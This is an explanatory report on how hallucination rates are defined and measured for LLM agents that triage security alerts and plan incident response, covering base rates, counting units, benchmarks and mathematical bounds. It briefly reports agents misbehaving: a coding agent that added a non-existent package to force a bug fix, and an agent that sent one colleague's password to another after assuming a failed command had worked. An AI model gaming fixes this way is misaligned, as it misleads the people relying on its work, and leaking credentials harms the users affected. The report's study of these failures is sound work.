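# Measuring Hallucination Rates in LLM Agents That Make Security Decisions

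## What security agents decide and what their logs record

A security agent is a program built around a large language model (LLM), an AI system that generates text and code. It reads security data, calls other software, and makes or recommends decisions over several steps. Many agents do work that until recently belonged to the staff of a security operations centre (SOC), the unit that monitors an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. LLMs and the agents built on them sometimes make claims that the evidence available to them does not support. Researchers call this hallucination, though their definitions differ. A hallucination rate is the share of an agent's claims, actions or complete investigations that contain hallucinations. To calculate this rate, a researcher has to know what the agent was deciding and what record it left.

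### The decisions

A security operations center (SOC) works from alerts, which are automatic notices that some activity matches a suspicious pattern. There are too many for anyone to read them all. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examines four years of alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, where the monitoring software produced between 24,000 and 134,000 network alerts a day for a team of nine. About 0.01% of the alerts were related to successful attacks.

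In alert triage, the first review of an alert, an analyst or now an agent either closes the alert as harmless or escalates it to someone who will investigate further. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) that a closed alert may get no further review. A wrong closure can therefore let an attack continue unnoticed, while a wrong escalation uses up analysts' time.

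Triage is hard largely because an alert can correctly match a pattern of activity that isn't dangerous. Yang and colleagues classed 49% of their alerts as benign triggers, meaning that the rule fired correctly but the activity had a legitimate explanation. One example is an alert about a vulnerable version of Java that an organisation knowingly keeps to support an old system. The alert doesn't include this explanation, so somebody has to look for it elsewhere, which is the case for giving the job to an agent with search tools.

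After a security incident, responders have to choose what to do, and the urgent part is containment, meaning actions that stop an attack from spreading. NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025), guidance from the US standards agency, distinguishes an incident, which endangers information or systems without lawful authority or breaks security law or policy, from an event, which is anything observable, such as a login. According to SecurityWeek's summary, the containment steps in *Federal Government Cybersecurity Incident and Vulnerability Response Playbooks* (2024), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA for other federal agencies, include isolating affected systems, updating firewall filtering, blocking unauthorised access and changing passwords. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (Lazer, Aryal and colleagues, 2026) reports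 that agents can already start containment in near real time.

Agents also look for weaknesses before anyone exploits them, and must decide whether a given weakness is present or absent. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 papers, describes how an agent can inspect code, trace how data moves through it, query a database of known vulnerabilities and run a proof of concept (a small demonstration attack). A demonstration that works is strong evidence that the weakness is present, but a finding of "absent" rests on a search that found nothing, so its reliability depends on how well the agent searched. Closing an alert also relies on a search that found no problem.

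### Inside the agent

An agent runs an LLM in a loop, whereas a bare LLM returns one response to one prompt. The agent observes the current state, picks an action, executes it, reads the result and picks again, perhaps dozens of times.

Several parts surround the model. The planning module proposes, compares or orders future actions. It may write a list of searches at the start or revise the list after each result. An LLM retains nothing between calls, so the memory module stores earlier actions and findings in a running file or a database and adds them to the prompt. A retrieval module fetches outside documents, such as threat reports or the organisation's own procedures, and adds them to the prompt too. The tool interface is a fixed set of operations whose parameters the model fills in. In Tsegai and colleagues' test environment, these operations are four ways of searching the stored alerts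 and logs, plus a lookup that matches identifiers to machines. The model writes a request, and ordinary software runs it and returns text.

Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, put the loop in symbols, and the symbols help. At step t the world has a true state s_t, which the agent never sees directly. The agent has a belief b_t about that state, and a goal g. One turn then goes:

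- plan: p_t = Φ(b_t, g)
- action: a_t = E(b_t, p_t)
- the world moves to a new state s_{t+1}, with probabilities that depend on s_t and a_t
- the agent receives an observation o_{t+1}, a partial view of the new state
- memory: m_{t+1} = L_M(m_t, a_t, o_{t+1}), from which the agent forms its next belief b_{t+1}

A false belief at step t therefore shapes the plan and the action, and through memory it can shape every later belief. The log of a run can contain the observations, the actions and any text the model wrote about its plans and beliefs, but it cannot contain the true state s_t. An evaluator needs another source of information about that state to show that a statement about the world is false.

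### One investigation, entry by entry

That record is the decision log, an ordered account of what an agent saw, stated and did, and the results it got back. *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (Eilertsen, Mavroeidis and Grov, 2026) includes enough sample output to follow one. The paper uses web server logs from a recorded attack and a hypothetical alert with the uninformative message "Suspicious behaviour". One LLM call plans the searches, software runs them, a second call summarises the results, and a third gives a verdict. The table lists the main log entries and where false information could enter.

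| Entry | What the log holds | How a false statement could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | The message, plus counts of recent network alerts | The message names no cause, which invites a guess |
| Search | Ready-made queries for the commonest alert types and busiest addresses, one query the model wrote itself, and a keyword search of text logs | The model requests a query or data field that does not exist |
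| Result | 286 failed logins, all for the user "daryl", from the address 127.0.0.1 | Software produces this entry, so the model cannot invent it, though a cap on query output may hide part of the picture |
| Stated finding | Probable credential abuse, confidence 0.9 | The model miscopies a number or supplies a cause that the records do not establish |
| Action | Verdict "malicious"; advice to reset daryl's password at once | The advice follows sensibly from a finding that is wrong |

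The sample plan includes a query named "timeline_alerts", which does not appear in the paper's list of available queries. Eilertsen and colleagues count it among the ready-made ones, so the list is probably incomplete, but a checker working from that list alone would mark the query as made up. The address in the log, 127.0.0.1, is the one a computer uses to refer to itself, so the log does not identify any outside machine. The sample summary reports the address accurately and lists it as an indicator of compromise. If the summary had also mentioned "an external attacker", the records would not have supported that claim, and a hurried reader might well have missed the error.

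The finding is the most important entry to check because the third call sees only the summary. If the second call invents a number, that number becomes the evidence for the verdict. The prompts tell the model never to invent data, but this doesn't verify that the summary is accurate. Eilertsen and colleagues also save fifteen fields for each run, including the verdict, the stated confidence, how many queries ran without error and how many returned anything, but no field records whether the summary was true.

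A finding can also get every number right and still draw a conclusion that the evidence doesn't support. Tsegai and colleagues describe an alert for a successful email login from an internal address. The investigating agent found seven successful logins to the same account within three minutes, judged them too close together for a person to have typed, and proposed escalation with 0.95 confidence. A second LLM, which received the evidence without the first one's reasoning, objected that the log contained no failed or external logins and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. A third LLM correctly closed the alert.

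A search can return nothing because the query was rejected or because it ran and found no match. This benchmark logs the two cases separately and records the error message for a rejected query. Anyone later checking a claim that "there was no other activity" needs this distinction, because only a query that ran gives the claim any support, and then only for the particular thing the agent searched for.

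### False alarms, missed attacks and base rates

In triage, a false positive is a harmless alert that the agent escalates, and a false negative is an attack alert that it closes. Yang and colleagues instead use "false positive" for an alert that mistakes harmless activity for an attack. The false-negative rate is the share of attack alerts that the agent closes, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless alerts that it escalates. The chance that an escalated alert is a real attack depends on both rates and on the base rate, which is the share of attacks among all alerts.

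*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applies this point to computer security, using the example of a medical test that is 99% accurate for a disease that one person in 10,000 has. That rate equals the 0.01% that Yang and colleagues found, so the same arithmetic applies here. Among a million alerts, 100 would belong to attacks. An agent that is right 99% of the time on both attack alerts and harmless ones would escalate 99 of the 100 attack alerts, along with 1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is 9,999. Fewer than 1 in 100 of the 10,098 escalated alerts would be real. An agent that closed every alert would be right 99.99% of the time but would catch no attacks.

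On the test set of Tsegai and colleagues, which has 225 attack alerts among 1,247, the same agent would escalate about 223 attack alerts and 10 harmless ones, so about 96% of its escalations would be real. Part of the gap between the two settings comes from definitions. The benchmark counts scanning and probing as attack activity, whereas the 0.01% covers only attacks that succeeded. At least another 27% of the alerts in Illinois came from attempts that failed. Most published tests contain far more attacks than a working SOC sees, because a realistic sample would contain almost none.

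Axelsson thought that a security officer would quickly learn to ignore all alarms if few of them were real. The proportion of real attacks can also affect an agent's overall hallucination rate. If the agent makes things up more often on attack alerts than on harmless ones, its overall rate will rise with the share of attack alerts, even if its behaviour on each kind stays the same.

### When a false statement becomes an action

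A false statement in a report can remain there until a reader catches it, but an agent that acts on one changes the environment it observes next. Lin and colleagues stress that a mistake in perception or reasoning can pass through several steps and accumulate other errors before anything visibly fails.

A security agent can do harm both by acting on a false finding and by wrongly closing an alert. Isolating the wrong server interrupts a service and leaves the compromised machine connected. CISA warns against tipping off an attacker, for instance by emailing the users of machines that may be compromised, so an unnecessary response to a false finding could alert a real intruder elsewhere on the network. NIST notes that an organisation's leadership may hold the authority over high-impact actions such as shutting down critical services, and an agent that only recommends actions leaves room for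 that decision. Lazer and colleagues grade AI systems on five levels of autonomy, from single answers to continuous self-directed work, and rate the security risk higher as supervision decreases. Closing an alert changes nothing on the network, but it ends the investigation that might have exposed the mistake.

It helps to count hallucinated claims separately from hallucinated actions. A hallucinated claim is a statement that the evidence available to the agent does not support, and a hallucinated action is one based on something the agent made up or misread. An investigation can contain several hallucinated claims and no hallucinated actions.

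### What a rate is made of

A 5% hallucination rate is meaningless without a rule for what counts as hallucinated (the numerator) and a unit to divide by (the denominator). The unit could be the claim, the action or the episode (one complete run of an agent on one incident or alert). The choice of unit can affect the rate more than any other factor. In November 2021 an attacker got into a single database server at the Illinois centre and used it against other machines. Yang and colleagues trace 1,069 alerts to one kind of login attempt from that server. An agent that misread this kind of alert would be wrong 1,069 times if the unit is the alert, and once if it is the break-in.

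The labels that sort items into true and false come from the ground truth, the record of what really happened, which takes a lot of work to establish. At the Illinois centre it came from forensic reports, and the investigation after an attack took 53 days on average. Research datasets get it with less effort by staging the attack. Tsegai and colleagues match each alert to an annotated list of the attackers' steps and count whatever does not match as harmless. For three of their 225 attack alerts, the stored logs also contain a line with the opposite label that differs only in its time stamp and process number. Eilertsen and colleagues count everything outside the attack window as harmless. Both conventions are reasonable, but each introduces some labelling errors.

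All of these labels also cover only the verdict. Nie and colleagues observe that final success does not show whether an agent used its evidence faithfully. If an agent had closed that harmless email alert by citing a maintenance notice that never existed, its verdict would still match the label, and the benchmark would score it as correct. Someone would have to search the log for the notice to discover that the agent had invented it.

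## What counts as a hallucinated action or claim, and how to count it

Researchers use at least four definitions of hallucination, and the same log can get very different labels depending on the definition. For example, an agent that correctly closes a harmless alert but cites a maintenance notice that never existed has hallucinated under only some of the published definitions.

### Naming something that does not exist

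Under the narrowest definition, an action or claim is hallucinated if it names at least one host, account, file, query or document that does not exist. An order to isolate a host called WEB-20 is hallucinated if the network has no such host. The claim about the maintenance notice also meets this definition.

*MIRAGE-Bench* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tests agents that browse websites, write code and operate computers. It mentions a coding agent that added a non-existent software package to force a bug fix, and web agents that click on buttons the page does not have. The narrow definition covers both, but not the misuse of something real. *LexAgentHallu* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for legal agents, lists 27 types of hallucination, including one for a statute or case that does not exist and a separate one for a real source that the agent misapplies.

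### Departing from the instructions, the history or the observations

Zhang and colleagues define a hallucination as an action that is unfaithful to at least one of three things the model had in front of it:

- the task instructions, for example when the agent oversteps a constraint or acts on a wish that the user never expressed
- the interaction history, for example when it repeats a completed step or ignores an earlier result
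- the current observations, for example when it misreads a file listing or assumes that a failed command worked

In one reported case, an agent had to message two colleagues about their passwords. The command to open the second conversation failed, and the screen still showed the first conversation. The agent carried on as if the command had worked and sent the second person's password to the first. The narrow definition would not count this error, because everything the agent named was real.

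A labeller should judge an action or claim against what the model received, which may differ from the truth. An agent that acts sensibly on a false log entry has been faithful to its input. Zhang and colleagues list the loss of earlier history, when a run outgrows the amount of text a model can process at once, among the causes of wrong actions that are not hallucinations. So if a memory module drops an earlier result and the agent runs the query again, the repetition is a mistake but arguably not a hallucination. To identify such cases, a labeller needs the prompt the model received at that step as well as the sequence of actions.

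Zhang and colleagues use "wrong action" for any incorrect or suboptimal behaviour that leads to an unwanted or failed outcome. For example, an agent might press the wrong button because it doesn't know the software, or attempt steps in an impossible order. They count as hallucinated only the wrong actions that result from made-up or misperceived information.

### Bringing recovery no closer

Two papers on planning the response to a break-in use a definition based on progress. The earlier is Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2025), in *Incident Response Planning Using a Lightweight Large Language Model with Reduced Hallucination*. They describe recovery as six stages: containing the attack, assessing its scope, preserving evidence, evicting the attacker, hardening the system and restoring services. The state s_t records which stages are complete at step t. J(s) is the expected number of further actions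 needed from state s if the LLM itself goes on choosing them, and I is the information about the incident. An action a_t is hallucinated if

J(s_t) − E[J(s_{t+1}) | a_t, s_t, I] = 0

An action counts as hallucinated if the expected time to recovery is the same after it as before it. The paper requires this "for all" unfinished states. Read literally, that would exempt any action that could have helped at some other point, even if it is now a pointless repeat. But the paper's later analysis lets the set of hallucinated actions vary with the current state, so the condition probably means only that the test applies in every unfinished state.

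The later paper is Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu (2026), in *Hallucination-Resistant Security Planning with a Large Language Model*. There T_t is the time remaining at stage t if all later actions are the best possible ones, and a_t is hallucinated if

E[T_{t+1} | a_0, …, a_t] ≥ E[T_t | a_0, …, a_{t−1}]

Changing "=" to "≥" means that actions that lengthen the response also count as hallucinated. Suppose a response needs six more actions. Patching a vulnerability that does not exist leaves six, so both formulas count it as hallucinated. Shutting down an unrelated server leaves seven, because somebody has to switch the server back on. The 2025 formula does not count this harmful action because the difference, 6 − 7 = −1, is not zero. The 2026 formula counts it because 7 is greater than 6. The 2026 paper gives both actions as examples of hallucination.

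The equality in the 2025 paper looks more like an oversight than a deliberate choice. The paper later defines δ as the smallest reduction in recovery time from any non-hallucinated action, and states that δ must be positive. This follows only if no action can lengthen recovery, or if actions that lengthen it also count as hallucinated.

The 2025 formula also depends on the model's own later actions, while the 2026 formula assumes the best possible follow-up. Suppose a search reveals a stolen password but the model never uses it. The search then has no effect on J, so the 2025 formula labels it hallucinated, although a competent responder would have benefited from it. The same search could get different labels in two agents' logs. The 2026 formula avoids this because its label doesn't depend on what the agent does next.

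Another problem with the 2025 version is that it treats each stage as either complete or incomplete. If an attacker holds three servers, isolating the first leaves containment incomplete, so the state does not change and the formula labels a good action as hallucinated. The 2026 formula tracks the actions taken so far, so it can account for partial progress.

Neither formula requires the agent to have made anything up. Neither is easy to apply, because the true recovery time depends on what the attacker does next, as Hammar and colleagues acknowledge in the 2025 paper. The 2026 experimental results cover a wider class of "ineffective" actions, which are either hallucinated or include unnecessary steps, so the percentage of ineffective actions is an upper limit on the percentage of hallucinated ones.

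### Producing a wrong final answer

*AgentHallu* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) counts a run τ as hallucinated if its answer, y(τ), differs from the correct answer, y*. The benchmark contains 693 recorded runs in which agents answered questions about science, mathematics and general knowledge or used software tools.

To find the step responsible, replace step t with its correct version and let the run continue from there. Call the new run τ^(t). The set of hallucinated steps is

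H(τ) = { t : y(τ) ≠ y* and y(τ^(t)) = y* }

and the responsible step is the earliest one, t* = min H(τ).

Under the AgentHallu definition, a run can have at most one responsible step, and a run with the right answer counts as free of hallucination even if some of its steps were wrong. This leaves out many errors. Among runs in which Zhou and colleagues' legal agents answered an objective question correctly, an average of 68% still contained at least one error about the law, and 37% contained at least one error in planning, memory or tool use.

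H(τ) can also be empty when the answer is wrong. If an agent makes two unrelated mistakes and either one is enough to make the answer wrong, correcting only one may not fix it. Liu and colleagues say they treat the initial error as the main source when there are several errors.

### One log under four definitions

This invented incident shows how much the labels can differ. An attacker uses the stolen password of an employee, Lena, to enter the web server WEB-2, then moves to the application server APP-4 and then to the backup server BAK-1. The alert that starts the episode and its attached log lines place the attacker on WEB-2 and APP-3, but APP-3 is an error caused by an out-of-date table of machine names. The agent's instructions list the web servers WEB-1 to WEB-4. After ten actions, the agent reports that WEB-2, APP-3 and BAK-1 were compromised.

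For simplicity, both "no progress" columns count the further actions that a competent responder would need, and ignore the all-or-nothing stages.

| Action | What happened | Does not exist | Unfaithful | No progress (2025) | No progress (2026) | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Search the logins on WEB-2 | Finds Lena's account in use from an outside address | – | – | – | – | – |
| 2. Isolate WEB-20 | Error: no such host | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
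| 3. Isolate WEB-2 | Succeeds | – | – | – | – | – |
| 4. Look up the outside address | A threat database lists it as hostile | – | – | – | – | – |
| 5. Repeat search 1 for the same period | Same result, with the earlier one still in the prompt | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
| 6. Disable Lena's account | Succeeds | – | – | – | – | – |
| 7. Isolate APP-3 | Succeeds, but the attacker is on APP-4 | – | – | – | Yes | Yes |
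| 8. Isolate BAK-1 | Succeeds. The agent cites a connection from WEB-2 that no result contains | – | Yes (disputable) | – | – | – |
| 9. Block the outside address | Succeeds | – | – | – | – | – |
| 10. Copy the disk of WEB-2 as evidence | Succeeds | – | – | – | – | – |
| **Rate per action** | | **10%** | **30%** | **20%** | **30%** | **10%** |

The faithfulness definition and the 2026 progress definition both give 30%, but for different actions. Both count the non-existent host and the repeated search. The faithfulness definition also counts the isolation of BAK-1, while the progress definition counts the isolation of APP-3 instead. Forcing the agent to cite real log entries could prevent action 8 but not action 7, which needs a correct table of names. A developer who saw only the two rates might wrongly conclude that they measured the same problem.

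The narrow definition and the AgentHallu definition both give a rate of 10%, but they count different actions. Correcting action 2 would save a step but leave the final report wrong. Correcting action 7 would fix the report, so the AgentHallu definition counts action 7 as the hallucinated step. But nothing the agent received pointed to APP-4, and a careful human analyst with the same alert would probably have isolated APP-3 too.

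Action 8 is the hard case. The agent based it on a connection it made up, so it fits Zhang and colleagues' description of a hallucinated action. But they also say that hallucinated actions are a subset of wrong ones, and this action was right. If an action must be wrong to count as hallucinated, the faithfulness rate falls to 20%.

One option is to judge an action by what the agent knew when it acted. Isolating a backup server without evidence is then a bad decision, even if it turns out well. This departs from the wording of Zhang and colleagues, who judge whether an action is wrong by its outcome. The difference rarely matters in their tests because they chose situations where the context contained enough evidence for a correct decision, but a security log may not contain enough. It seems better to count action 8 as hallucinated, since an agent that acts on invented connections will eventually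 isolate a healthy server.

### Counting claims, actions or episodes

Suppose the agent also wrote 25 checkable statements during this episode, and two had no support. One said that the network included WEB-20, and the other that WEB-2 had contacted BAK-1. The hallucination rate for this same run is then 8% if you count claims, 30% if you count actions (under the faithfulness definition) and 100% if you count episodes.

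The statement that the attacker was on APP-3 is not one of the two, because the alert supported it. In earlier research on text generation, Zhang and colleagues call a conflict with the input "intrinsic" hallucination and a conflict with external, verifiable information "extrinsic" hallucination. The APP-3 statement is extrinsic because it agrees with the input but not with the facts. A checker with access to the correct table of names would mark it as false, and counting false claims as well as unsupported ones would raise the claim rate to 12%.

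A per-action rate converts into a per-episode rate if errors are independent. When each action has a probability h of being hallucinated, an episode of n actions contains at least one hallucinated action with probability

1 − (1 − h)^n

In their 2026 paper, Hammar and colleagues report average hallucination probabilities of 2% with an abstention rule and 6% without it, and the complete system needs about 12 actions per recovery. Over 12 actions, a rate of 2% per action could mean that 1 − 0.98^12, or about 22%, of episodes include a hallucinated action. At 6% per action, the share would be about 52%. To keep it below 5%, the rate per action would have to be no more than about 0.4%.

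The per-episode rate also depends on episode length. If each action has a 2% chance of being hallucinated, an episode of 30 actions has a 45% chance of including at least one hallucinated action. An agent that investigates more thoroughly can therefore have a higher per-episode rate even though each of its actions is just as reliable.

The assumption that errors are independent is probably false. Zhou and colleagues found that types of error cluster within runs. In the most extreme pair, agents that confused the rank of legal sources also mixed up doctrinal positions about seven times as often as chance would predict. For a given rate per action, clustering lowers the share of affected episodes because the errors fall in fewer episodes. If every episode has 12 actions, a 2% rate could affect anywhere from 2% of episodes (if every action in those episodes is hallucinated) to 24% (if no episode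 has more than one hallucinated action). A 6% rate could affect anywhere from 6% to 72%. So the agent with the 6% rate could have fewer affected episodes than the agent with the 2% rate.

Zhou and colleagues found a milder reversal when they ran the same model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in two agent frameworks. A hallucination appeared in 89.0% of runs with ReAct, a general framework, and 91.1% with LawThinker, a legal one. But LawThinker did better on "density", the share of the applicable types of error that a run contains. Its density was 25.8% for errors about the law, against 27.9% for ReAct, and 23.3% for errors of process, against 24.7%. The gaps are small, but they would be enough to change the order of two systems on a leaderboard.

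Which items enter the denominator can matter as much as the unit. MIRAGE-Bench measures hallucination at selected high-risk decision points, such as just after a command has silently failed. Its hallucination rate is the number of clearly hallucinated responses divided by the number of these frozen situations. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, had a rate of 34%. This does not mean a third of its actions in an ordinary run would be hallucinated, because an ordinary run includes many easy steps.

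MIRAGE-Bench also has a middle category, "incomplete", for an agent that keeps searching without making anything up or recognising the difficulty. If an incomplete response earns half the credit of a faithful one, as the scoring scale of 0, 1 and 2 suggests, GPT-4o's published averages imply that about 18% of its responses were incomplete. Counting those as failures would raise its rate from 34% to 52%.

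The runs in AgentHallu are even less like a random sample. Liu and colleagues removed runs that ended without a completed answer, runs with only one or two valid steps, and runs on which four LLMs agreed completely. Of the 693 remaining runs, 443 (64%) contained hallucinations. This rate describes a deliberately difficult test set. An evaluator of security agents would also have to decide what to do with unfinished runs, since an agent that stops halfway through responding to an attack may leave the attacker in place without having made any false statement.

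### The Artificial Analysis rate

The best-known figure called a "hallucination rate" uses another denominator. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, put 6,000 factual questions to LLMs that had no access to tools, and told them that it was better to decline than to answer wrongly. With c correct answers, p partly correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions, the rate is

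i / (p + i + a)

The denominator excludes correct answers, so the rate shows how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often it is wrong overall. Two models from the original paper illustrate the difference. The first two rows below are published figures, and the other two are calculated from them.

| Measure | GPT-5 (high) | Claude 4.5 Haiku |
|---|---|---|
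| Accuracy: correct, out of all questions | 39% | 16% |
| Artificial Analysis hallucination rate | 81% | 26% |
| Incorrect, out of all questions | about 49% | about 22% |
| Incorrect, out of answers that were fully right or wrong | about 56% | about 58% |

Definite answers from GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Haiku were wrong almost equally often, even though GPT-5's published hallucination rate is three times as high. Haiku declined far more often, and it also answered far fewer questions correctly.

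The rate can even rise when a model improves. If a model answers 50 questions correctly and 10 incorrectly, and declines 40, its rate is 10/(10 + 40), or 20%. If it later answers 30 of the declined questions correctly and still makes the same 10 errors, its rate rises to 10/(10 + 10), or 50%.

The news article *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* wrongly describes the hallucination rate as incorrect answers divided by total answers. It gives Gemini 3 Pro Preview an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%, which cannot both be shares of all answers because they add up to 142%. The correct denominator is the 46% of questions the model did not answer correctly, and 88% of those is about 40% of all questions. Subtracting that from 54 gives a net score of about 13.5, which fits the score of 13 in the same article.

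The current version, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, keeps the original formula, and newer models do much better on it. In autumn 2026, Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, while Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, with a rate of 11%. Carbon's two figures imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and only about 5% incorrectly. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* scores accuracy and the hallucination rate as separate components of its overall index. This is sensible because neither can be interpreted without the other. None of these figures measures the hallucination rate of a security agent, which can look things up and may make errors by misreading what it finds.

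### Abstention and verbosity

Abstention means declining to act, usually to ask for more evidence or a human decision. Suppose an agent faces 100 decisions and would hallucinate in 6 of them. If it passes 20 decisions to a person, including 4 of those 6, it takes two hallucinated actions. That is 2.5% of the 80 actions it takes and 2% of the 100 decisions it faces.

If the agent had picked those 20 decisions at random, they would have included 1.2 hallucinations on average. The remaining 4.8 would still be 6% of the 80 actions taken, but only 4.8% of the 100 decisions faced. So an agent can lower its rate by abstaining more often if the denominator includes abstentions. If the denominator covers only the actions taken, abstaining lowers the rate only when the agent abstains on decisions where it is more likely than average to hallucinate. That rate is undefined for an agent that always abstains,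 because it has taken no actions.

A combined score does not entirely solve this. Jackson and colleagues also report an index that subtracts incorrect answers from correct ones and gives nothing for abstaining. They note that a model that declined every question would score 0 and rank fourth among the 36 models they tested, though even the most cautious of those models attempted 42% of the questions. Evaluators of a security agent can guard against this problem by reporting the number of decisions it passed to people alongside its hallucination rate.

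Hammar and colleagues (2026) describe a system that abstains before any action reaches the network. The LLM proposes several actions and predicts how long recovery would take after each. If the predictions disagree too much, the system rejects the proposals, collects feedback from an expert or a virtual copy of the network, and tries again. Counting only the final actions measures the whole system, while counting every proposal measures the LLM itself. MIRAGE-Bench gives an agent full marks for faithfulness when it recognises that it lacks information and asks for it, and keeps that response in the denominator.

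Longer output can lower the claim rate while raising the episode rate. If a report makes 10 claims and 2 are unsupported, its claim rate is 20%. Adding 30 correct statements copied from the alert lowers that rate to 5% and makes the two unsupported claims harder to find. For the episode rate, longer output can only add opportunities for error. Zhou and colleagues found an error about the law in nearly every run on open-ended analysis tasks, compared with about 81% of runs on predicting judgments and 82% on questions of legal knowledge. They suggest that shorter outputs leave less room for hallucination.

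Actions are also hard to count, because an agent can bundle several steps into one. Hammar and colleagues allow an action to be a single command or a compound procedure. The first action in one of their sample plans both disconnects an infected server and blocks the address it was contacting. If one half were wrong, an evaluator could count one hallucinated action out of one, or one out of two. Two agents' hallucination rates are comparable only if the evaluator divides both agents' logs into claims and actions by the same rule.

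### A narrow or a broad definition

A narrow definition is useful mainly because people can apply it consistently. An annotator can establish whether WEB-20 exists without judging what the attacker would have done next or how another responder would have acted. Causes are harder to judge, and Liu and colleagues' annotators agreed less often about which step was responsible than about whether a run was hallucinated. A narrow rate also helps identify a particular fault and its remedy. If the definition covers every unhelpful action, a weak model, a missing log and an out-of-date table of names all raise the same rate, and "hallucination" means little more than "error".

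Lin and colleagues come close to that point when they define agent hallucinations as "fictitious or erroneous operations". This definition could cover actions 2, 5, 7 and 8 in the invented log, for a rate of 40%. However, they add that such errors often arise spontaneously inside the agent, which would be a reason to leave out action 7.

The argument for a broad definition is that it includes the more harmful errors. The order to isolate WEB-20, which doesn't exist, changed nothing, but isolating APP-3 interrupted a working service. Software often rejects an invented name but accepts a real name used in the wrong place. A rate based on the narrow definition can therefore consist largely of the least dangerous mistakes, and a developer could reduce it to zero by filtering out invented machine names, without making the agent's decisions any safer. An organisation deciding whether to let an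 agent isolate servers needs to know how often the agent isolates the wrong one, whatever the cause.

Both arguments are sound, but they support measuring different things. Evidence and usefulness can have separate labels, which for the ten actions gives:

| | Brought recovery closer | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by what the agent had received | 1, 3, 4, 6, 9, 10 | 7 |
| Not supported | 8 | 2, 5 |

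The bottom row gives the hallucination rate under the faithfulness definition, and the right-hand column gives it under the 2026 progress definition. With both labels, action 7 counts as an error but not a hallucination, and action 8 counts as a hallucination even though it helped. A labeller can fill in the rows from the log and the prompts but needs the ground truth for the columns.

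## What mathematical bounds on the hallucination rate guarantee

A measured hallucination rate describes only labelled actions. A mathematical bound extends it to unlabelled ones if certain assumptions hold. Hammar and colleagues prove three such results in their two papers on planning the response to a break-in. The sampling bound limits how far the true rate can exceed a measured one. The lookahead condition specifies how accurate an agent's predictions must be for comparing them to rule out hallucinated actions. The abstention threshold limits how often a hallucinated action gets past a filter. All three use the papers' definition of a hallucinated action as one that brings recovery no closer.

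### The sampling bound

Let h be the true probability that the LLM proposes a hallucinated action, and let h̄ be the share of hallucinated actions in a labelled sample of L actions. Then, for any margin ε above zero,

P(h ≥ h̄ + ε) ≤ exp(−2ε²L)

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages of independent trials, implies that the chance of the sample understating the true hallucination rate by ε or more shrinks exponentially as the sample grows.

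In their 2025 experiment, Hammar and colleagues used 30 labelled actions and a confidence of 99%. Setting the right-hand side to 1% and solving for ε gives a margin of about 28 percentage points. If 3 of the 30 actions were hallucinated, the measured rate would be 10%, but the true rate could be as high as 38%. A margin of 5 points needs about 920 labels, and 1 point needs about 23,000, because halving the margin takes four times as many labels.

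Hoeffding's inequality doesn't account for how rare hallucinations are, so its bound is looser than necessary when the rate is low. If none of the 30 actions were hallucinated, an exact binomial calculation would give an upper limit of 14%, half of Hoeffding's. With 90 labeled actions and no hallucinations, the exact limit would fall to 5%. The exact calculation is the better choice for an evaluator who expects a low rate.

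Both calculations are valid only if the labelled actions are independent. Suppose the 30 actions come from six incidents, and the LLM tends to interpret each incident either correctly or wrongly throughout. The sample then provides about as much information as six independent actions, for which the Hoeffding margin is 62 points. The bound also applies only to individual proposals from the LLM, before any planning filters them.

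### The lookahead condition

The 2025 system generates N candidate actions with the LLM. For each candidate, the LLM simulates the rest of the recovery M times, predicting the new state and choosing the next action until it predicts that all six stages of recovery are complete. The system then picks the candidate whose simulated recoveries are shortest on average. The experiments used three candidates and three simulations of each.

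Hammar and colleagues prove that this choice is never hallucinated if at least one candidate is good, M is large enough for the averages to be accurate, and

δ > 2η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1)

The symbols mean the following:

- δ is the smallest reduction in expected recovery time that any non-hallucinated action brings.
- ‖J‖ is the longest expected recovery time from any unfinished state, and ‖J̃‖ is the longest that the LLM predicts.
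- η measures how wrong the LLM's predictions are. For a given state and action, add up the differences between the predicted and true probabilities of every possible next state, ignoring signs. η is the largest such sum, and it runs from 0 (perfect) to 2.

The formula follows from how prediction errors build up. A simulated recovery lasts up to ‖J̃‖ steps, the candidate action adds one more, and the error at each step can distort the estimate by up to η‖J‖. Each estimate can therefore be wrong by up to η‖J‖(‖J̃‖ + 1). In the worst case, the estimate is too short by that amount for a hallucinated action and too long by that amount for a good one, which gives the factor of 2. If the true difference δ is larger than both errors together, they cannot reverse the ranking.

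The average recovery in the experiments took about 13 actions. With both recovery times at 13 and δ at 1, the right-hand side is 2 × 13 × 14 × η, or 364η, so η must stay below about 0.003. Misplaced probability counts twice in η, since it is missing from one outcome and added to another, so the LLM may misplace only about 0.14%. For example, if isolating a server is certain to complete containment, the LLM must give that outcome a probability of at least 99.86%. It must be this accurate for every unfinished state and every action it could write. These inputs are generous, because δ is set by the least useful helpful action, and ‖J‖ by the worst starting point rather than the average one.

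The paper acknowledges that δ and η are probably unknown in practice. It suggests estimating δ from incidents with known recovery outcomes, and η by comparing the LLM's predictions with records of past incidents. But showing with 99% confidence that an action has its expected effect at least 99.86% of the time would take about 3,350 successes in a row from the same state. Past incidents can't supply that many trials for even one action, although a virtual copy of the network might.

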